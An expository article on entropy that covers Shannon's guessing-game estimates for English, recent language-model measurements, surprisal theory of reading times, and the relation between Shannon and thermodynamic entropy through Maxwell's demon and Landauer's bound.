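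In one passage of 129 symbols, the player guessed 89 correctly, or 69%. In SMALL OBLONG, the player missed S and M, guessed ALL and the space, missed O, B and L, and guessed ONG. Most errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible.

Shannon then wrote out the passage with a dash for each correct guess, so that SMALL OBLONG became SM----OBL---. He argued that this reduced text contains all the information in the original, because an identical twin of the player, who always makes the same guess in the same situation, could recover the whole passage from it. At each dash the twin would guess correctly, as the player did, and everywhere else the reduced text supplies the letter.

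Shannon wrote that the twin must be "mathematically, not just biologically identical". He also described a version without a twin, in which the player writes down in advance a guess for every possible group of preceding letters. Two machines with copies of that list could then send only the reduced text over a line. Like an engineer's table of probabilities, the list has to be the same at both ends, because a receiver who guessed differently at a dash would fill in the wrong letter.

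In a second version, the player kept guessing each letter until it was right, and Shannon wrote down the number of guesses. One passage began "There is no reverse on a motorcycle". The R of REVERSE took 15 guesses and the V took 17, but the letters after the V took 1, 1, 1 and 2. In MOTORCYCLE, the M took seven guesses, the first C took four, and every other letter took one. Over the passage's 102 symbols, the first guess was right 79 times, the second 8 times and the third 3 times. The twin can also reconstruct the text from the sequence of guess counts.

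This second translation turns the complicated dependencies among letters into a simple imbalance in a string of numbers, most of which are 1s. Shannon could therefore estimate the entropy of English from how often each number occurred.

### From guesses to bits

The frequencies of the guess numbers set limits on the entropy but don't determine it. Suppose a player guessing letters in a simpler language is right on the first guess three quarters of the time and always right by the second. With these results, the entropy could be 0.81 bits per letter, if every letter is a choice between two possibilities with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, or 0.5 bits, if half the letters are certain and the rest are even choices between two.

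Shannon proved that these two patterns are the extremes. If qᵢ is the share of letters that an ideal player gets on guess i, then

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F(N) ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ.

The upper bound treats the guess numbers as independent symbols, and ignoring any dependence among them can only raise the estimate. The lower bound assumes that the letters still possible at each point are equally likely, which gives the smallest entropy consistent with the scores.

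Shannon got the frequencies from 100 samples of 15 letters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone, and from a further test in which the player already knew 100 letters. The player could consult frequency tables and a dictionary. A player who knows no preceding letters does best by guessing a space, which is right 18% of the time. The player's first guess was right 58% of the time with five letters known and 80% of the time with 100 known. With 100 known, the bounds on entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The maximum for 27 symbols is 4.76 bits, so the redundancy is between about 73% and 87%. Shannon summarized the results as about one bit per letter and a redundancy of roughly 75%.

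These bounds come from 100 guesses at one author's prose. The upper bound holds for any guesser, apart from sampling error, but Shannon proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser. He believed that the lower-bound formula was loose enough to more than make up for human mistakes.

Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, had a compression program play the game to estimate where the true figure lies between the bounds. The program gives each letter an explicit probability, so its average surprisal can be compared with the bounds calculated from its guesses. On the whole of Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, the bounds were 1.42 and 2.45 bits per character, and the program's average surprisal was 2.06, about 63% of the way from the lower bound to the upper. After the first 10,000 characters, it had been 91% of the way. Mahoney inferred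 that the figure for English, with much better predictors, is 1.1 bits per character or less, but this is an extrapolation from a program that used only the last five characters to predict the next.

### Guesses and bets

A player can also bet on the next letter, which reveals more than a guess does. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King turned Shannon's guessing game into a gambling game. If players divide all their money among the 27 symbols and the stake on the right one pays 27 for 1, a player who put a share p on that symbol ends up with 27p times as much money. Over a long text, the average base-2 logarithm of that factor is 4.76 minus the player's average surprisal in bits, so a player with an average surprisal of 1.3 bits multiplies their money by about 11 per letter.

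Mahoney reports that Cover and King obtained between 1.3 and 1.7 bits per character for individual players, and 1.3 when they combined the results. He objects that people assign too much probability to unlikely events, as they do when they buy lottery tickets, and that this inflates the estimate.

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, explain why guessing and betting give different kinds of evidence by distinguishing between predicting an outcome and estimating its distribution. Someone who wants to guess a coin toss correctly as often as possible should always say heads, whether the coin lands heads six times in ten (an entropy of 0.97 bits) or nine times in ten (0.47 bits). The player in Shannon's guessing game likewise picks the most likely option, however likely it is. The guesses do not contain the probabilities, so Shannon had to estimate them from a long record of right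 and wrong guesses, and even then he got only a range.

Wagner and Abend were writing about language models, which give a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far. Developers first train a model to match the text it sees, which is estimating a distribution. They often train it further to give good answers, which rewards the single best response. After that, its probabilities need not match how often people write each continuation. This matters less for measuring the entropy of English than for most uses, because the code length of a real text under any model is still an upper limit on the entropy. If the further training makes the model's probabilities fit real text less well, the limit is looser.

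### Language models and the entropy of English

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used four language models to extend Shannon's measurement from 100 characters of context to about 10,000. Three were published models (OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B), and the fourth was a smaller-scale model that they trained themselves. They ran the models on long passages of web text and recorded the average surprisal of each token given all the earlier ones.

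At 100 characters, the code lengths fell within Shannon's bounds. Shannon had concluded from his results that the entropy levels off around there, but the code lengths for web text kept falling slowly up to 10,000 characters. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly, so the decline is unlikely to be specific to one model, although all four were trained on large collections of web text. Scheibner and colleagues also checked for long-range structure without a language model, by counting pairs of characters a fixed distance apart. The mutual information between characters was tiny but still measurable at distances of thousands of characters.

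Part of the decline occurs because a larger share of tokens become almost certain as the context grows, with a surprisal close to zero. The other tokens also become somewhat easier to predict, possibly because a long text gradually reveals its subject and its author's habits. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) models the decline in this way. In its model, a reader uses the earlier text to learn hidden features of the whole, as a receiver learns a coin's bias from its tosses, and the code length falls towards a limit as a power of the context length. The measurements have noise of about 0.02 bits per character at long contexts, which makes a very slow decline hard to tell from a flat line.

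Scheibner and colleagues also consider the possibility that characters depend directly on others thousands of characters away. Neither explanation determines where the decline ends. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg argued from Shannon's data that the entropy per character might fall towards zero as the context grows. The total information in a text would still increase with its length, but each new page would add less than the one before. The new curves fall much more slowly than Hilberg's, but they don't rule out a limit of zero.

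Code length also varies with genre. Poems from Project Gutenberg, a library of free electronic books, had much longer code lengths than web text or Wikipedia, and their curve seemed to reach a plateau. Scheibner and colleagues leave open whether poetry is inherently less predictable or the models were trained on less of it.

English would have a single entropy only if all English texts behaved like samples from one source and the estimated entropy per letter levelled off as the context grew longer. Estimates differ between genres, and for ordinary prose nobody has found the context length at which they level off. A figure such as "one bit per letter" is therefore definite only if the type of text, the length of context and the predictor are specified.

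Another 2026 estimate is also close to Shannon's. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used the model Llama-3.3-70B to estimate the entropy of 925 Reddit stories at 3.7 bits per token. They count three to four characters per token, which gives roughly one bit per character. With the four to five characters per token that Scheibner and colleagues measured, it would be closer to 0.8. The estimates were lower for children's stories and higher for modern poems.

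Zhong and colleagues also suggest where the redundancy comes from. They had a language model split each story into a few coherent chunks, then split each chunk again, and so on down to single words. A simple random process that divides text into at most four parts at a time reproduced the sizes of these chunks. The entropy of that process is about 2.5 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), almost the same as the 2.56 nats measured for the words, and the two figures moved together across four kinds of text. But the process does not model word choice or grammar at all, so the match is suggestive but does not show that uncertainty about how a text divides produces the uncertainty about its words.

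| Predictor or method | Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| One player's guesses (Shannon) | A biography, 100 letters known | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Combined bets (Cover and King) | English prose | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Zhong and colleagues) | Reddit stories | About 0.8 to 1.2 |

Methods of estimating entropy can also go badly wrong. Scharringhausen (2026), in *Entropy in Large Language Models*, counted how often short sequences occur in 11.5 million words of written American English, with contexts of up to six symbols, and extrapolated to infinite context. The resulting estimate was 0.716 bits per word, less than a fifth of a bit per letter. This is too low because most long sequences occur only once in a collection of that size, which makes whatever follows them look certain. Scharringhausen acknowledges this undersampling. The same procedure gave a negative entropy, which is impossible,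 for some of the text generated by language models.

### Do surprising words take longer to read?

Surprisal may also predict how hard a word is for a reader to process. In 2001 the linguist John Hale proposed that a word is hard to process to the extent that it rules out sentence structures the reader had considered possible. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) explain the connection in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*. A word's surprisal is the logarithm of the ratio between the total probability of the structures that fit the sentence before the word and the total probability of those that still fit after it. If a word eliminates structures that held three quarters of the probability, its surprisal is 2 bits.

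In 2008 Roger Levy gave a more general account, showing that a word's surprisal equals the change it causes in beliefs about the whole sentence. Belief change is usually smaller than surprisal. The two are equal here because each hypothesis specifies every word of the sentence, so the next word would have no surprisal for someone who knew the true hypothesis. Levy interpreted the belief change as the effort of moving mental resources from some interpretations to others.

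The resulting theory, called surprisal theory, says that reading time increases in a straight line with surprisal:

reading time = a × surprisal + b.

Because the relationship is logarithmic, raising a word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.0099 should save as much time as raising it from 0.01 to 0.99. Researchers traditionally measure a word's probability with the cloze test, in which people read the start of a sentence and supply the next word. With a hundred participants, perhaps one person will supply a word of probability 0.0099 and nobody a word of probability 0.0001, so researchers can hardly distinguish the two words this way. They therefore take probabilities from language models.

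In 2013 Nathaniel Smith and Levy found a logarithmic relation between a word's probability and its reading time, using data that included 35 people reading passages of American English. These participants pressed a key to reveal each word, a procedure called self-paced reading. Cory Shain and colleagues repeated the analysis on a larger scale in 2024. According to Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, they found that a straight line in the logarithm of probability fitted reading times better than the alternative curves did. Yoshida and colleagues add that surprisal from language models predicted reading times better than cloze probabilities did.

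Less predictable words take slightly longer to read. With probabilities from GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, each extra bit of information in a word adds about two milliseconds of reading time, so a word a thousand times less probable than another takes about 20 milliseconds longer.

### Garden-path sentences

The theory does worse on garden-path sentences, which mislead the reader. In "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", most people take "fed" as what the girl did, and have to start again when they reach "remained". In fact, the girl was fed the lamb. Adding "who was" before "fed" removes the ambiguity, so researchers can compare reading times for the same words with and without it.

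Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues did this in 2024 with 2,000 participants and three types of garden path. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, do the calculation for sentences like the one about the girl. People took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "remained" and the two words after it in the ambiguous version. GPT-2's surprisal for the three words was about 4 bits higher. At two milliseconds per bit, that predicts a delay of 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too short. Surprisal also predicted the wrong order of difficulty for the three types of sentence.

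Either reading difficulty involves more than surprisal, or GPT-2's probabilities differ from a reader's. They could differ because people keep only one or two interpretations in mind, while a language model in effect keeps many. Timkey and colleagues tested this with models that build explicit sentence structures and can hold only a limited number of them, from 1 to 1,000. Models that held fewer structures predicted longer delays, but these were still far shorter than readers' actual delays, even when the researchers removed the correct interpretation from the model's list. Timkey and colleagues conclude that readers probably need an additional process, such as rebuilding the sentence's structure.

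Yoshida and colleagues asked whether any language model's surprisals could match people's reading times on garden-path sentences. They adjusted the smallest version of GPT-2 so that its surprisals fit those times, then tested it on sentences with different words in the critical places. The adjustment raised the share of the delay that the model accounted for in the three types of sentence from 7%, 19% and 15% to 73%, 83% and 73%. The model also became better at predicting reading times for ordinary stories and articles, but worse at predicting the text itself, by about 0.6 bits per token on one set of stories.

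The same method largely failed on a difficulty that researchers usually attribute to memory. People read "attacked" more slowly in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator", although the verb is easier to predict in the first. The best adjusted model accounted for only 22% of this effect, so adjustment evidently can't produce every pattern with the data available. Still, the researchers had fitted the garden-path model to reading times, so its success shows that suitable probabilities exist but not that readers use them.

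Hale has since helped to develop an alternative. In *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026) split surprisal into the change in beliefs about the sentence's structure and the surprisal that remains once those beliefs have changed. "The dog chased the cat" and "the dog chased the table" have the same structure, so the last word changes structural beliefs by similar amounts, but "table" is much more surprising. They trained a program to assign probabilities to structures without words and measured how far each new word shifted those probabilities, using a generalisation of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This measure fitted reading times on garden-path sentences better than word surprisal did.

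This result is the closest thing in this research to a direct test of surprisal against belief change, although programs computed both numbers without measuring the readers' own beliefs. The result also depends on which beliefs are counted. If they include beliefs about words as well as structure, Levy's equation applies and the two measures are the same.

### Better predictors, worse fits

If readers' expectations follow the statistics of English, a model that predicts English better should also predict reading times better. This held for a while, but in 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported that the fit to reading times improves with model size only up to about the smallest GPT-2, then gets worse. Cotterell reviews the follow-up work, which found the same decline across four model families and four sets of reading data.

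*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rules out one explanation for why surprisal from larger models predicts reading times less well, which is that those models have already seen the test passages. The decline remains when researchers remove those passages from the training data. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) found the same decline in predicting brain scans.

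The most plausible cause is that large models predict rare words much better than people do, so their surprisal for those words is too low to match reading times. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading* (2026), a study of Chinese, reviews this and other explanations. Large models also predict too little delay for names and too much for small grammatical words such as "of". In line with this, *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) found that models predict reading time best when they behave as if they relied on short runs of words. A word's frequency often improves the prediction even after accounting for its surprisal, so surprisal does not seem to capture everything about probability that matters to a reader.

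*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) offers a partial defence. A language model computes its probabilities in a series of layers, and in large models the middle layers track reading times well even though the final output does not. This may help researchers find a better measure, but the final output predicts English best and still fits reading times less well.

### Whose probabilities?

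Surprisal depends on the receiver's probability model, and researchers cannot observe a reader's model directly. Cotterell argues that this makes the theory that surprisal predicts reading effort empty unless something else fixes the probabilities. Suppose that only three words can follow some phrase, and that reading them takes 1, 2 and 2 units of effort. Probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 give surprisals of 1, 2 and 2 bits, which match the efforts exactly. If the efforts were 10, 11 and 11, the same probabilities would fit with a constant of 9 added. Cotterell proves that, under mild conditions, probabilities can be found to fit any pattern of difficulty, so no reading experiment could refute a theory that leaves them open.

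In practice the theory could be refuted, because researchers assumed that readers' probabilities match those of written text. The poor fit of large models counts against that assumption, but not conclusively, since the relevant text might be conversation instead of web pages, as Cotterell acknowledges.

Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal is Not a Theory*, object to treating language models as interchangeable. They compared GPT-2 and two other models of similar size with people's completions of 3,085 sentences. The best correlation between a model's probabilities and people's answers was about 0.45, and agreement was worse for less probable words, which have high surprisal. The models also computed their probabilities differently from layer to layer. A good fit between one model's surprisals and reading times is therefore weak evidence of how people read.

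Cotterell's remedy is to derive the reader's probabilities from facts about people that don't come from reading times, such as the limits of memory. In 2022 Michael Hahn and colleagues took a step in this direction. They assumed that readers forget some earlier words, and calculated which words a reader with limited memory should keep to be surprised as little as possible. For sentences with nested clauses, their model's predictions differed sharply from those of ordinary surprisal, and three experiments confirmed the model's predictions. But the model's next-word probabilities still came from GPT-2.

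## Why Shannon entropy matches Boltzmann-Gibbs entropy, and how far

Physicists had used Shannon's formula for decades before he applied it to messages. Ludwig Boltzmann and J. Willard Gibbs developed it in statistical mechanics, which explains heat and pressure by the motion of large numbers of particles. The probabilities in their formula describe which state a gas or a crystal is in, not what a reader expects, and an experimenter can check the resulting entropy with a heater and a thermometer.

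### Microstates and macrostates

The concept of entropy in physics came from the study of heat engines. In the 1860s Rudolf Clausius defined the rise in a body's entropy as the heat it absorbs divided by its absolute temperature, provided the heating is reversible. A gram of ice absorbs about 334 joules as it melts at 273 kelvin, so its entropy rises by 1.22 joules per kelvin. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system never decreases.

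Clausius's definition does not mention particles. Boltzmann connected it to them by distinguishing two descriptions of the same body. A microstate specifies the exact position and momentum of every particle. A macrostate specifies only a few measurable properties, such as energy and volume. Each microstate belongs to one macrostate, but a macrostate usually contains a vast number of microstates. If W is that number, Boltzmann's entropy is

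S = k ln W,

where ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

Gibbs allowed the microstates to have different probabilities:

S = −k Σ p ln p.

If all W microstates are equally likely, each has probability 1/W. Gibbs's sum then has W equal terms of (1/W) ln W, so S is again k ln W. Boltzmann's formula is therefore the special case of Gibbs's for equal probabilities, just as Hartley's logarithm is the special case of Shannon's formula.

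Gibbs's formula differs from Shannon's only in the constant and the base of the logarithm. One bit corresponds to k ln 2, or about 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin. By this conversion, melting ice adds 3.8 bits per molecule, so identifying the exact state of the water rather than the ice would take about 3.8 more yes-or-no answers per molecule.

Tribus and McIrvine (1971), in *Energy and Information*, consider mixing half a mole each of two isotopes, versions of the same element whose atoms differ in mass. Mixing them raises the entropy by about six joules per kelvin, or 6 × 10²³ bits. A person sorting the mixture one atom at a time would have to make the same number of decisions.

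### Counting arrangements

Shannon's formula also follows from Boltzmann's by counting. *Boltzmann Entropy, Gibbs Entropy, Shannon Information*, a set of lecture notes, describes how Boltzmann divided the possible states of a single particle into cells. The pressure and energy of a thin gas depend on how many particles are in each cell, but not on which ones. A macrostate is larger when more assignments of particles to cells give the same counts.

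With N particles and n₁, n₂ and so on in the various cells, the number of arrangements is

W = N! / (n₁! n₂! …),

where N! is the product of all whole numbers up to N. For large n, Stirling's approximation gives ln n! ≈ n ln n − n. Substituting it for each factorial, the terms without logarithms cancel because the nᵢ add up to N. What remains is

ln W ≈ N ln N − Σ nᵢ ln nᵢ = −N Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ = nᵢ/N is the share of particles in cell i. The logarithm of the number of arrangements is N times the entropy of the shares.

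The same count applies to messages if letters replace cells and positions in the message replace particles. For Shannon's source with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the base-2 logarithm of the exact count, divided by the message length, approaches the entropy as messages get longer.

| Length of message | log₂ of the number of arrangements | Length × 1.75 bits | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
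| 8 | 9.7 | 14 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 1,736 | 1,750 | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,749,971 | 1,750,000 | 0.002% |

The shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the message's length, so its share of the total shrinks toward zero as the message gets longer. For 10²³ particles in the same proportions, it would be about 114 bits out of 1.75 × 10²³, too little for any instrument to detect. Entropy matches the logarithm of the count almost perfectly in a gas because a gas has so many particles, but the match is poor for a short message.

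Carcassi, Aidala and Barbour (2021), in *Variability as a better characterization of Shannon entropy*, use the same derivation to argue that entropy measures how varied the members of a collection are. If 48% of a country's pets are cats and 27% are dogs, the formula applies to those shares even though nothing about them is uncertain. Uncertainty arises when someone picks a pet and another person has to work out what kind it is. In the paper's terms, Gibbs's entropy is the variety of microstates within a macrostate, and the entropy Boltzmann calculated by counting is the variety of particles within a single microstate.

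### Jaynes's derivation from incomplete knowledge

As a graduate student, the physicist Edwin Jaynes found Shannon's work in the library at Princeton. According to Holmes's *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Jaynes later ranked it as the most important scientific work since the discovery of the Dirac equation, a foundation of particle physics. It appealed to him because Shannon had derived the entropy formula without any physics, so the usual argument could be reversed, starting from inference and deriving the physics of heat.

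In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes (1957) proposed that, when we have only partial knowledge, we should assign the probabilities with the highest entropy among all those that agree with what we know, because any other choice would assume something extra. Suppose an experimenter knows only a physical system's possible energies, E₁, E₂ and so on, and its average energy U.

The answer is the Boltzmann distribution,

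qᵢ = e^(−βEᵢ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of all the terms e^(−βEᵢ), which makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is the number that makes the average energy equal U. To see that no alternative does better, take any other probabilities p with the same average energy. Someone who believes q when the truth is p has an average surprisal, in natural units, of

−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = βU + ln Z.

This does not depend on p, so it also equals the entropy of q. Average surprisal under a wrong model always exceeds the true entropy, so p must have lower entropy than q.

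The simplest example has two energy levels, 0 and ε, with an average energy of ε/4. The probabilities must be 3/4 and 1/4, and their entropy is 0.811 bits, or 7.8 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin. The ratio of the probabilities, e^(−βε), is 1/3. In physics β is 1/(kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, so ε = kT ln 3.

The entropy formula agrees here with Clausius's definition, in which the change in entropy is the heat absorbed divided by the temperature. If the system absorbs a tiny amount of heat δ, the probability of the upper level rises by δ/ε. Differentiating the entropy formula shows that the entropy rises by k ln 3 × δ/ε, which equals δ/T.

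With only two energy levels, 0 and ε, the average energy fixes the probabilities, so there is no entropy left to maximise. Suppose there is a third level at 2ε and the average energy is 4ε/7. The probabilities 3/7, 4/7 and 0 give this average, with an entropy of 0.99 bits, and so do 5/7, 0 and 2/7, with 0.86 bits. The Boltzmann distribution is 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, with 1.38 bits. The other two distributions each give zero probability to a level that the average energy does not rule out.

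Jaynes concluded that the usual rules of statistical mechanics need no physical argument. Even if their predictions turned out wrong, he held, they would still be the best estimates available from what was known. They would be, but a false prediction would still need an explanation. It would lie in the physics that the rules assume, which is the list of possible states and the idea that energy is the only quantity worth fixing. The rules succeed for gases because physicists have got both of those assumptions right.

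### Where the name came from

The best-known story of how Shannon's measure came to be called "entropy" comes from Tribus, who said that Shannon told it to him in 1961. Shannon had thought of calling the measure "information" and then "uncertainty", until the mathematician John von Neumann suggested "entropy". Von Neumann's reasons were that the formula already had that name in statistical mechanics and that, as Tribus and McIrvine report it, "no one knows what entropy really is", so Shannon would always have the advantage in a debate.

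Lesne (2011), in *Shannon entropy*, quotes a second version, in which Shannon says that his theory is in excellent shape except that he needs a good name for "missing information". Both versions may be embellished. Years later, Shannon told an interviewer who asked about the story that he was quite sure he and von Neumann had no such exchange. He had already used the word "entropy" in a confidential report on cryptography in 1945. In his 1948 paper, he credits no one with the name and notes only that in the physical version of the formula each p is the probability that a system is in a particular cell of its phase space, the space of all its possible microstates.

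### What the probabilities must be about

Shannon's formula works for any set of probabilities, but it gives a physical entropy only if they are the probabilities of a physical system's microstates. This is the main condition for Shannon entropy to match Boltzmann-Gibbs entropy.

A page of 3,000 characters holds 21,000 bits at seven bits per character, a typical figure for computer storage. Multiplying by k ln 2 gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per kelvin. Warming the sheet of paper by one degree at room temperature raises its physical entropy by about 0.02 joules per kelvin, roughly 10¹⁷ times as much. The two figures are unrelated because the first comes from counting the texts the page might have carried, and the second from counting the arrangements of the molecules in the paper.

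The entropy of the text also depends on the receiver, unlike the physical entropy of the paper and ink. In an example Lesne uses, a receiver who expects one of Shakespeare's plays can identify it from the first few words, while anyone else needs the whole text.

The match also requires probabilities for microstates of the whole system, not for each particle separately. Boltzmann also used a formula built from the probabilities of a single particle's position and momentum. In *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, Jaynes (1965) proved that this formula gives the right entropy only when the particles do not interact. Otherwise it gives the entropy of an imaginary gas with the same density and temperature but no forces between its molecules. The error grows in proportion to the size of the system, so it does not disappear in large samples.

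Forces between molecules make some combinations of positions more likely than others, just as spelling makes some combinations of letters more likely. A formula that treats molecules one at a time cannot account for this.

The positions and momenta of particles vary continuously, so the number of microstates in Boltzmann's count depends on how finely one divides them into cells. The cell size adds a constant to the entropy. This constant cancels when one compares two states of the same gas. In quantum mechanics, a confined system has discrete states, so there is no cell size to choose. Texts do not have this problem because alphabets are discrete.

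### A quantity that never changes

Gibbs's formula appears to conflict with the second law. In an isolated system, the laws of motion take each microstate to exactly one later microstate, and never take two microstates to the same one. The probabilities therefore move to new microstates without changing in value. Gibbs's entropy depends only on those values, so it stays constant, while physical entropy often rises.

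For example, suppose a partition confines a gas to the left half of a box, and the right half is empty. When someone removes the partition, the gas fills the box. Each molecule now has twice as much room, so the physical entropy rises by one bit per molecule. But Gibbs's formula, applied to the probabilities that the laws of motion produce, gives the same value as before.

One common repair is to blur the probabilities over small cells, a procedure called coarse-graining, after which the entropy does rise. Jaynes objected that the rise then comes from the blurring and depends on the cells someone chose. He started from the entropy that experimenters actually measure. At equilibrium, it equals the highest value of Gibbs's entropy among all the probabilities that agree with the measured energy, which is the value for the Boltzmann distribution. From this he proved the second law in a few lines:

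1. The system starts in equilibrium, so its measured entropy equals its Gibbs entropy.
2. A process without any flow of heat, such as moving a piston in an insulated cylinder, leaves the Gibbs entropy unchanged.
3. The system settles into a new equilibrium. Its new measured entropy is the maximum for its new energy, so it can't be less than the unchanged Gibbs entropy.

The exact probabilities for the gas in the box still reflect that it began on the left, through delicate relations among the positions and velocities of its molecules. Reversing every velocity at once would return the gas to the left. An experimenter with a pressure gauge and a thermometer can't use those relations, so they don't affect the measured entropy.

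Others drop Gibbs's formula outside equilibrium. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) argues that the second law concerns Boltzmann's entropy, k ln W, applied to the macrostate that an individual system is actually in. The two formulas agree closely for a large system in equilibrium but need not agree out of equilibrium. On this view, the entropy of the gas rises because the gas moves into a macrostate with vastly more microstates, regardless of what anyone knows about it.

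Macrostates differ enormously in size. Two states that differ by a millionth of a calorie of heat at room temperature differ in their number of microstates by a factor of about e to the power 10¹⁵. But *Boltzmann Entropy, Gibbs Entropy, Shannon Information* points out that the explanation also needs an argument that the motion of the particles carries the gas out of small macrostates and into large ones. Both sides also need some assumption about which microstates the gas is likely to have started in.

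### Does entropy depend on what someone knows?

Even if physical entropy measures missing information, forgetting something about a gas does not change the gas. In *The Gibbs Paradox*, Jaynes (1992) explains that entropy belongs to the class of microstates that share the properties an experimenter observes or controls. He accepted that entropy therefore depends on a human choice but denied that this makes it arbitrary. Two experimenters who control different properties may put the same microstate in different classes and give it different entropies, and neither is wrong.

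His example is an imaginary future discovery that argon comes in two kinds, identical except that only one dissolves in a yet undiscovered element he calls whifnium. Today, anyone who mixes two samples of argon is correct to report no change in entropy, because no experiment can separate the samples again. After the discovery, someone who mixes pure samples of the two kinds in equal amounts will report an increase of nR ln 2, where n is the total number of moles and R is the gas constant, 8.31 joules per kelvin per mole. For one mole that is 5.8 joules per kelvin.

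The two reports have different practical consequences. At 300 kelvin, a person with whifnium could in principle extract about 1,700 joules of work by letting the two kinds mix, while a person without it could extract none. To someone unaware of whifnium, the extra work would look like a violation of the second law. Jaynes therefore argued that the law holds only as long as nobody manipulates a property outside the chosen set.

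Thermodynamic entropy depends on which properties are controlled, but once that set is fixed, everyone who measures the heat gets the same answer. An engineer who forgets the pressure of a boiler is more uncertain about the steam, but the steam's heat capacity is unchanged. A reader's model of English has no such external check, since two readers with different expectations can both be right about how surprised they were.

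### Are the two entropies one quantity?

Tribus and McIrvine argue that Shannon's function and Clausius's are the same, not merely analogous. Carcassi and colleagues think even the term "information entropy" is misleading, because the quantity is not defined on physical states and is unconnected to irreversible processes or equilibrium.

Attard (2024), in *Information vs Thermodynamic Entropy*, tries to settle with algebra whether the two entropies match. Attard gives each microstate a weight w and an entropy k ln w, and defines the thermodynamic entropy as k times the logarithm of the total weight. Shannon's formula then gives the thermodynamic entropy minus the average entropy of the microstates. In an isolated system, every microstate has the same weight, which can be set to 1, so the Shannon and thermodynamic entropies are equal. In a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings,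 the weights differ and the two entropies are not equal.

The two-level system from Jaynes's derivation shows why Attard's entropy differs from Shannon's. The levels have weights of 1 and 1/3, which total 4/3, so Attard's entropy is log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The lower level has an entropy of zero and the upper one −1.585 bits, for a probability-weighted average of −0.396 bits. Subtracting this average from 0.415 gives Shannon's entropy, 0.811 bits.

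The −1.585 bits are the change in the surroundings' entropy. When the system is in its upper level, it has taken energy ε from the surroundings, which lowers their entropy by k ln 3, or 1.585 bits. Attard's total therefore covers the system and its surroundings, whereas Shannon's formula covers only the system. The same is true of Attard's worked example, a gas of non-interacting quantum particles. Since the system's 0.811 bits passed Clausius's test of heat divided by temperature, there is good reason to keep calling it the system's physical entropy.

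Attard is right, however, that the second law applies to the total entropy of a system and its surroundings. Water loses entropy when it freezes, but its surroundings gain more. No law drives messages towards higher entropy. The uncertainty per page of an article is about the same at the end as at the beginning, as Attard remarks of his own paper.

Shannon and Boltzmann-Gibbs entropy share a formula, which gives physical entropy when the probabilities are those of microstates in equilibrium. It is harder to say whether probabilities that describe what someone knows can ever have physical effects.

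### Maxwell's demon and Szilard's engine

In 1871 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that operates a trapdoor between two vessels of air at the same temperature. It lets fast molecules pass only one way and slow ones only the other. One vessel heats up and the other cools down without any work being done. The second law appears to fail because the being knows which molecules are fast.

In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle of Maxwell's demon to a single molecule in a box at temperature T. The demon slides a partition into the middle and finds out which half contains the molecule. It places a piston against the partition from the empty side, then removes the partition. The molecule pushes the piston back to the end of the box, drawing heat from the surroundings to replace the energy it spends. A single molecule in a volume v exerts a pressure of kT/v, so the total work done as the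 volume doubles is kT ln 2.

At room temperature, kT ln 2 is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Finding out which half of the box the molecule is in gives the demon one bit. When the demon uses that bit to extract work, the surroundings lose heat kT ln 2 and therefore entropy k ln 2, the physical equivalent of one bit. An unreliable instrument lowers the limit on work. Takahiro Sagawa and Masahito Ueda showed that the extra work is at most kT ln 2 times the mutual information, in bits, between the molecule's position and the reading. If the instrument is wrong one time in ten, the mutual information is 0.53 bits, and the demon can gain at most 0.37 kT on average.

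Something must offset the entropy that the surroundings lose. In 1951 Léon Brillouin argued that the demon has to illuminate the molecules to see them, and that the light creates more entropy than the demon can remove. Tribus and McIrvine treat this argument as a refutation of the demon, but it covers only measurements made with light. In 1982 Charles Bennett described measurements that in principle need no minimum amount of energy, as long as the demon's memory starts in a known, blank state.

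### Landauer's bound

Bennett's solution relied on an argument that Rolf Landauer of IBM had published in 1961. After a cycle of Szilard's engine, the demon's memory holds a record, "left" or "right". To repeat the cycle, the demon must erase the memory with one procedure that works for either record. Two equally likely states become one, so the entropy of the memory falls by k ln 2. By the second law, the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, so erasing the memory releases at least kT ln 2 of heat and uses up all the work gained from the engine.

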